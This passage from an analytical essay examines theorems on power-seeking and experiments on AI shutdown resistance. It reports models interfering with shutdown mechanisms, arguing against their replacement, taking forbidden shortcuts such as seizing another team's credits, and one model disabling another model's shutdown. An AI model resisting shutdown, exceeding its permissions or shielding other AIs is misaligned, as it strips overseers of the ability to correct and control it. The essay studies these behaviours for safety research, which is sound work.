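The same count works for other procedures:

| How the procedure chooses | Orders that favor death | Orders that favor neither | Orders that favor survival |
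|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome with the highest value | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The outcome with the lowest value | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| At random among all three outcomes | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Always death | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes utility is as likely to survive as one that maximizes it, because survival leads to two of the three outcomes and either could have the lowest value. An agent that picks any outcome worth at least 3 never favors death, although it is often indifferent.

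The procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing the values never changes what it does. Turner and Tadepalli call it "stubborn". It faces the same ghost and fruit as the others, and staying alive still leaves more outcomes reachable, but it shows no tendency to survive.

It also matters whether the parameter describes preferences over actions or over outcomes. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless the first move is down. If an agent ranks only these five moves and takes its favorite, four fifths of the possible rankings lead to death. If it ranks the final screens of the game and takes the moves that lead to its favorite, most rankings lead it to move down, because only a living player can reach most of those screens. Turner and Tadepalli make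 a similar distinction between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a destination chosen at random.

An agent must also be able to find its options. The first room of the game contains a key, and a sword lies several rooms away. If each item has a different positive reward, a learning algorithm that can explore those rooms will stay in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword, so swapping their rewards makes it leave. An algorithm that never finds the way out stays under every reward function. Turner and Tadepalli give DQN, an algorithm from 2015, as an example of one that fails to get out. The environment is the same in both cases, but the other rooms affect only an agent that can reach them.

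### Whether an agent could easily have had other values

Even for a retargetable agent, the theorems count rearrangements of its values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that these rearrangements are "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even though most rearrangements of its values would favor staying on. Thorstad suggests that the theorems are really meant to show that such an agent is lucky, because it could easily have had one of the other arrangements if its designers had trained it slightly differently.

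To show why this doesn't follow, he imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces someone who enjoys robbery and thinks helping is terrible, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have become that person. His chance of becoming a criminal also doesn't rise with the number of crimes available, even though helping comes first in a smaller share of the ways to arrange the values. If he could also blackmail or murder her, that share would be a quarter, and with 99 possible crimes it would be 1 percent.

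Thorstad thinks the same may be true of a superintelligent machine. It could reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity even if its training data and its capacity for moral learning were far from perfect. But a machine could know that people would prefer it to shut down without sharing that preference, so the reply works only if training shapes the machine's values as well as its knowledge.

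The best defense of the theorems starts from Turner and Tadepalli's argument that useful training methods tend to be retargetable, because a good method is one that developers can aim at many different tasks. The same method would produce an agent with different values if someone gave it a different reward function, so the theorems' swapping of values corresponds to something developers could do. Redirecting a training method this way is much easier than redirecting a person's upbringing.

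This makes other values possible but doesn't make them likely. Suppose training gives an agent the intended values, which favor shutdown, 99 percent of the time and a random arrangement the rest of the time. The chance that the agent favors staying on is then 0.5 percent if there is one alternative to shutdown and 0.99 percent if there are 99. Adding more alternatives can never raise it above 1 percent. The theorems describe only what happens when training fails, so on this model Thorstad is right that the number of bad options hardly matters when training is reliable.

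The number of options matters much more if training gets every value slightly wrong. Suppose the designers intend "off" to be worth 3 and every alternative to be worth 0, but training adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. With one alternative, the agent ends up preferring it to "off" about 2 percent of the time. With 99 alternatives, the agent prefers at least one of them about 32 percent of the time, because each alternative is another chance for a large error. If the designers intend "off" to be worth 10, the agent almost never prefers an alternative in either case.

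In Thorstad's example, the gap between helping and robbing is 101, so ordinary errors could hardly reverse it. His objection is therefore strong where training leaves a wide gap between good and bad outcomes, but weak where the gap is narrow and many alternatives have independent errors. We can't determine from the theorems which case applies to a real machine. Turner and Tadepalli's formal definition reflects this limit, because it requires the swapped settings to be among those under consideration. If a given kind of agent can't have the swapped settings, the count doesn't apply to it.

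### What follows from unequal options alone

In the simplified Pac-Man game, two thirds of the orders lead a maximizer to survive. Removing the apple lowers the share to one half for the same agent. In the original game, replacing the maximizer with the stubborn procedure lowers the share to zero. The environment therefore creates the option asymmetry, but the tendency to survive depends on both the environment and the selection rule.

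An option asymmetry supports conclusions about what is possible and what a goal would lose, even if we assume nothing about the agent. A robot that goes through the "off" door at the fork can never play chess, so it will fail if that is its goal. The asymmetry also supports the prediction that if a procedure is retargetable over the endings, it will favor the open door under at least as many settings as it favors "off".

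To predict that a real system will avoid shutdown, one has to add several claims about that system:

- It selects actions for their outcomes, and it can find the actions that lead to the outcomes it favors.
- The values that favor staying on are likely for a system of its kind, and not merely numerous.
- Its reason to stay on outweighs anything it cares about on the other side, such as obeying its operators or avoiding harm.

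The last of these is easy to overlook because a reward function combines everything the agent cares about into one number. If obedience has enough weight in that number, the agent may accept shutdown even though staying on would help with all its other goals. That weight depends on the agent's values, which the layout of the environment doesn't determine.

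## What experiments with AI agents show

Researchers can test some of these claims on real systems. They give a language model a task and tools, obstruct it or threaten to switch it off, and record what it does. The most informative experiment would keep the task fixed and vary only what the agent would lose by being shut down. The shutdown could be permanent or temporary, a successor could take over or not, and the agent could have work left to do or none. If the agent resists shutdown because it would lose options, it should resist more when it would lose more of them.

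Whether a shutdown is permanent matters only to some agents, however. Suppose a model's only goal is to submit answers to ten math problems today, and someone switches it off after the third. It fails whether it runs again next week or never. If such a model resists more when the shutdown is permanent, either it cares about something beyond its task or it is reacting to how people describe the shutdown.

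### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, measured how often agents take shortcuts that their operators usually forbid. They wrote seven office tasks, each with an approved procedure. In one, the agent must keep a cloud service from running out of credits and can take credits from another team. In others, it can use an account that isn't its own, override a maintenance stop, or interfere with the controls that will soon shut down the machine it works on. Only some of the shortcuts concern survival, but most preserve resources, access or time to finish.

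Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all. They took the shortcut in 5.1 percent of runs.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids the shortcut, and the approved procedure works | 1.9% |
| Baseline, but someone is monitoring the agent | 2.9% |
| Baseline, but the policy is vague | 6.7% |
| Baseline, but the stakes are critical | 1.9% |
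| Critical stakes plus existential framing | 1.4% |
| Policy permits the shortcut, and it helps | 8.1% |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, and the approved procedure can't succeed | 17.6% |

When the policy permitted the shortcut, agents took it far more often if it helped with the task, and when the policy forbade it, they took it nine times as often if nothing else would work than if something else would. Dramatic language had no such effect, which counts against the idea that the models were imitating stories about machines that fight to survive.

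Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also examined the records of the 86 runs that counted as shortcuts. In 78 of them, the agent linked the shortcut to its task in its own messages, and in 74 it had tried the approved procedure first. Only 11 of the 1,680 runs contained clear signs that the agent suspected a test, though an agent can suspect one without writing so. In ten of those 11 runs, it didn't take the shortcut.

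These results support the claim that agents choose actions for their outcomes. They don't show that agents value having many options, because each agent had one task, and an agent whose procedure couldn't succeed had to choose between failing and breaking a rule.

The choice also depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17 percent of their runs and accounted for two thirds of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the approved steps left the cloud service 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both models had the same options, so the difference came from how each selects actions, as one would expect from Turner's argument about psychology. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on three tasks, a reminder to report obstacles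 reduced the shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18.

### Telling a model that it will never run again

The best-known shutdown experiments are in Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* (2025). A model worked through simple math problems until it received a message that its next request for a problem would shut down its computer. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still resisted in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

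In another condition, Palisade Research told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if the computer shut down. Over about 1,000 runs per condition, resistance to shutdown rose substantially in every model tested. An agent with goals beyond the math problems would respond this way.

But the ordinary version left open whether the model would run again, so the experiment didn't compare a permanent shutdown with a temporary one. The added warning is also dramatic. Palisade Research thinks the models likely took the situation for fiction. If so, they may have been playing the part of a machine that fears death.

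The models still resisted when the researchers made it clear that only the computer environment would be shut down, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, so concern for their own survival can't be the whole explanation. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade's researchers favor the explanation that some models learn to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions during training that rewards success.

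Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown but did not always eliminate it. In the 2025 post, codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47 percent of runs after an instruction to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Palisade later tested thirteen models, and Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs when not told to comply. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to zero for GPT-5, 2 percent for o3 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2 percent.

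Live Science, by contrast, reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent under the strictest wording. The two accounts may describe tests that put the instruction in different places. Palisade Research found that models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which developers write, than when it came from the user. Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

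The behavior also occurs outside math problems. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026), a model controlled a robot dog on patrol. After seeing a person press the shutdown button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. An instruction to allow shutdown made this less frequent but did not eliminate it in simulation.

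### Replacement, and shutdown after the work is done

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) used a similar set of math problems but a stricter standard, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 percent of runs without an instruction about shutdown and in 84 percent with one. When the researchers told it clearly that shutdown took priority over the math, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and it did so again when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time under both versions. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* confirmed the effect of clear instructions in 100 runs with o4-mini.

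With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that setting is probably below 0.3 percent. But the threat of replacement came with an instruction that already produced full compliance. The models may still have valued continued existence, but the instruction outweighed it. A weak preference for survival could appear only where instructions conflict, and Palisade's "never run again" warning increased resistance under those conditions.

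A reader's rerun of Palisade's experiment fits this interpretation. In the discussion of Palisade's online post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), the reader reported telling o4-mini and codex-mini that they would earn points for shutting down if a shutdown notice arrived, and otherwise for finishing the task. Adding a line much like "you will never run again" then made no appreciable difference. The reader took this as evidence that the models care about completing the current task and not about future ones.

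Google DeepMind also ran a test in which it requested the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, so no goal was at stake. All three models complied every time. This matches LeCun's reply about the coffee robot, that the incentive to avoid shutdown ends once the coffee has arrived. It is also evidence against a general tendency to resist shutdown. The models could still have a lasting goal, because ending one run may do little to hinder that goal if the developer keeps the weights. The pattern may also not be general, since a commenter on the post pointed to experiments by Anthropic that seem to show models resisting shutdown even without a specific goal.

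Models' suspicion that they are being tested complicates all these results. In 89 percent of the runs where Gemini was told to allow shutdown but didn't comply at once, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. One participant in the discussion compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Most players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle. Suspicion can also reduce self-preservation. Palisade Research notes that Anthropic found more self-preservation when models wrote that they believed a scenario was real.

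Participants in the same discussion disagreed about what the results mean for instrumental convergence. One distinguished between a model avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task and a general tendency toward self-preservation that training might instill, and argued that the first explains everything in these experiments. Another replied that the danger doesn't depend on a general tendency, since a system that worked out anew in each session that survival is useful would behave in much the same way. The reply is right about what the theory requires, but researchers would have to vary the goal widely to show that an incentive is convergent, and these experiments gave the models only the goal of solving a set of math problems.

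### Interrupted and canceled work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) covered many more tasks by inserting stop requests into records of programming work. It tested seven models on two benchmarks and on recorded conversations with developers, using six wordings at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one benchmark, 3.6 percent on the other and 1.4 percent in the developer conversations. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 had failure rates of 0.3 percent or less in all three settings, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 percent on one benchmark.

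One of the six messages nearly removed the goal by telling the model that the team had canceled the task and would not use its changes. This message produced the least noncompliance in all three settings, although it was the only one that did not order the model to stop. In the developer conversations, the rate was 0.3 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for a plain request to stop. An agent that acts for results should behave this way, because further work on a canceled task achieves nothing. The messages also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

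In another version of the experiment, the models could not check where a request came from. After a warning that they had used 95 percent of their budget, they failed to comply in 20.6 percent of tests on one benchmark and 31.1 percent on the other. After a message from a human overseer, the rates were 0.9 and 3.1 percent. Both messages ended with nearly the same order to stop and terminate immediately, so a tendency to avoid termination can't explain the gap. At least some models seem to have treated the budget warning as a deadline. Kimi K3, for example, wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

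Uncertainty about who sent a request explains part of the noncompliance. When Fable 5 had no way to check, its noncompliance rate on one benchmark rose from zero to 23 percent. But in the developer conversations, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues also classified the models' stated reasons for not complying. The priority of the task accounted for 12 to 26 percent of failures, depending on the setting, and being nearly finished accounted for another 5 to 14 percent.

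Biyani and colleagues also asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The benchmark transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.98. The developer conversations averaged 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use, but their noncompliance rate fell between those of the two benchmarks. Noncompliance therefore didn't consistently rise or fall with how recognizable a test was. The study did not vary whether a shutdown was permanent.

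### Who takes over

If an agent resists replacement because it would no longer be there to pursue its goal, it should resist less when its successor resembles it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model considered 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model favored keeping the current system when playing that role and favored the replacement when playing the candidate. Scores ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4.

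The researchers then added various lines to the prompts for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before it answers.

| Added line | Score of the standard version | Score of the reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will also answer | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |

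The scores fell when the successor was a modified version of the current system, as the argument about goals predicts. But a fine-tuned version is probably also easier to install, which is an ordinary reason to accept it in either role. The reasoning version's score varied by about 15 points between runs with no line added to the prompt, so its changes could be largely noise. It also scored nearly as low when the prompt said that it was being evaluated.

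The models may also have been acting out their assigned roles. Migliarini and colleagues compared the answers given in both roles with those of a neutral judge of the same scenarios. The candidate's answers usually agreed with the judge's, but in the models with the highest scores, the current system's answers often disagreed, so the bias came mainly from the role that faced replacement. This doesn't establish whether the models had a reason to survive or a learned idea of how a system under threat ought to argue. Hao and Ho found that short dialogues about what "I" refers to can change which replacements a model accepts, which makes the learned explanation more plausible.

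### Lost options or a trained dislike of shutdown

A model can also learn to talk about lost options. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on examples in which an assistant argues against its shutdown by pointing to unfinished work, accumulated context and working relationships. The models then made similar arguments in new conversations, including one about a university help desk moving accounts. So when a model lists what would be lost in a shutdown, that is weak evidence that those losses motivate it.

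Some behavior fits imitation of people better than the argument from options. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a history of good interactions with. The prompts didn't stress the importance of any task. The other model's survival doesn't obviously give Gemini more options, but people often protect those who have treated them well.

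Researchers would have to vary the word "shutdown" and the consequence independently to tell whether an agent is responding to lost options or to the word itself. They could call a ten-minute pause a "shutdown", after which the agent resumes its task, and call the permanent deletion of the agent and its work "maintenance". An agent that responds to lost options should resist the maintenance, while one that dislikes the word should resist the pause. Researchers could also tell the agent its chance of being restarted and measure how much of its task score it would give up to stay on. By the restart formula, a far-sighted agent with lasting goals should give up more as that chance falls. An agent whose goal is to reduce electricity use should sometimes switch itself off, but a trained dislike of shutdown would discourage this.

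Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Google DeepMind kept the shutdown but removed the unfinished task, and Biyani and colleagues canceled the task. Resistance was absent or rare in both cases, which suggests that agents resist in order to finish the task rather than because they dislike the word "shutdown." Palisade Research made the loss permanent but also changed the tone of the message. None of these experiments varied the wording and the consequence independently, so the extra resistance when agents were told they would never run again could reflect either a loss of future options or a familiar story about death.
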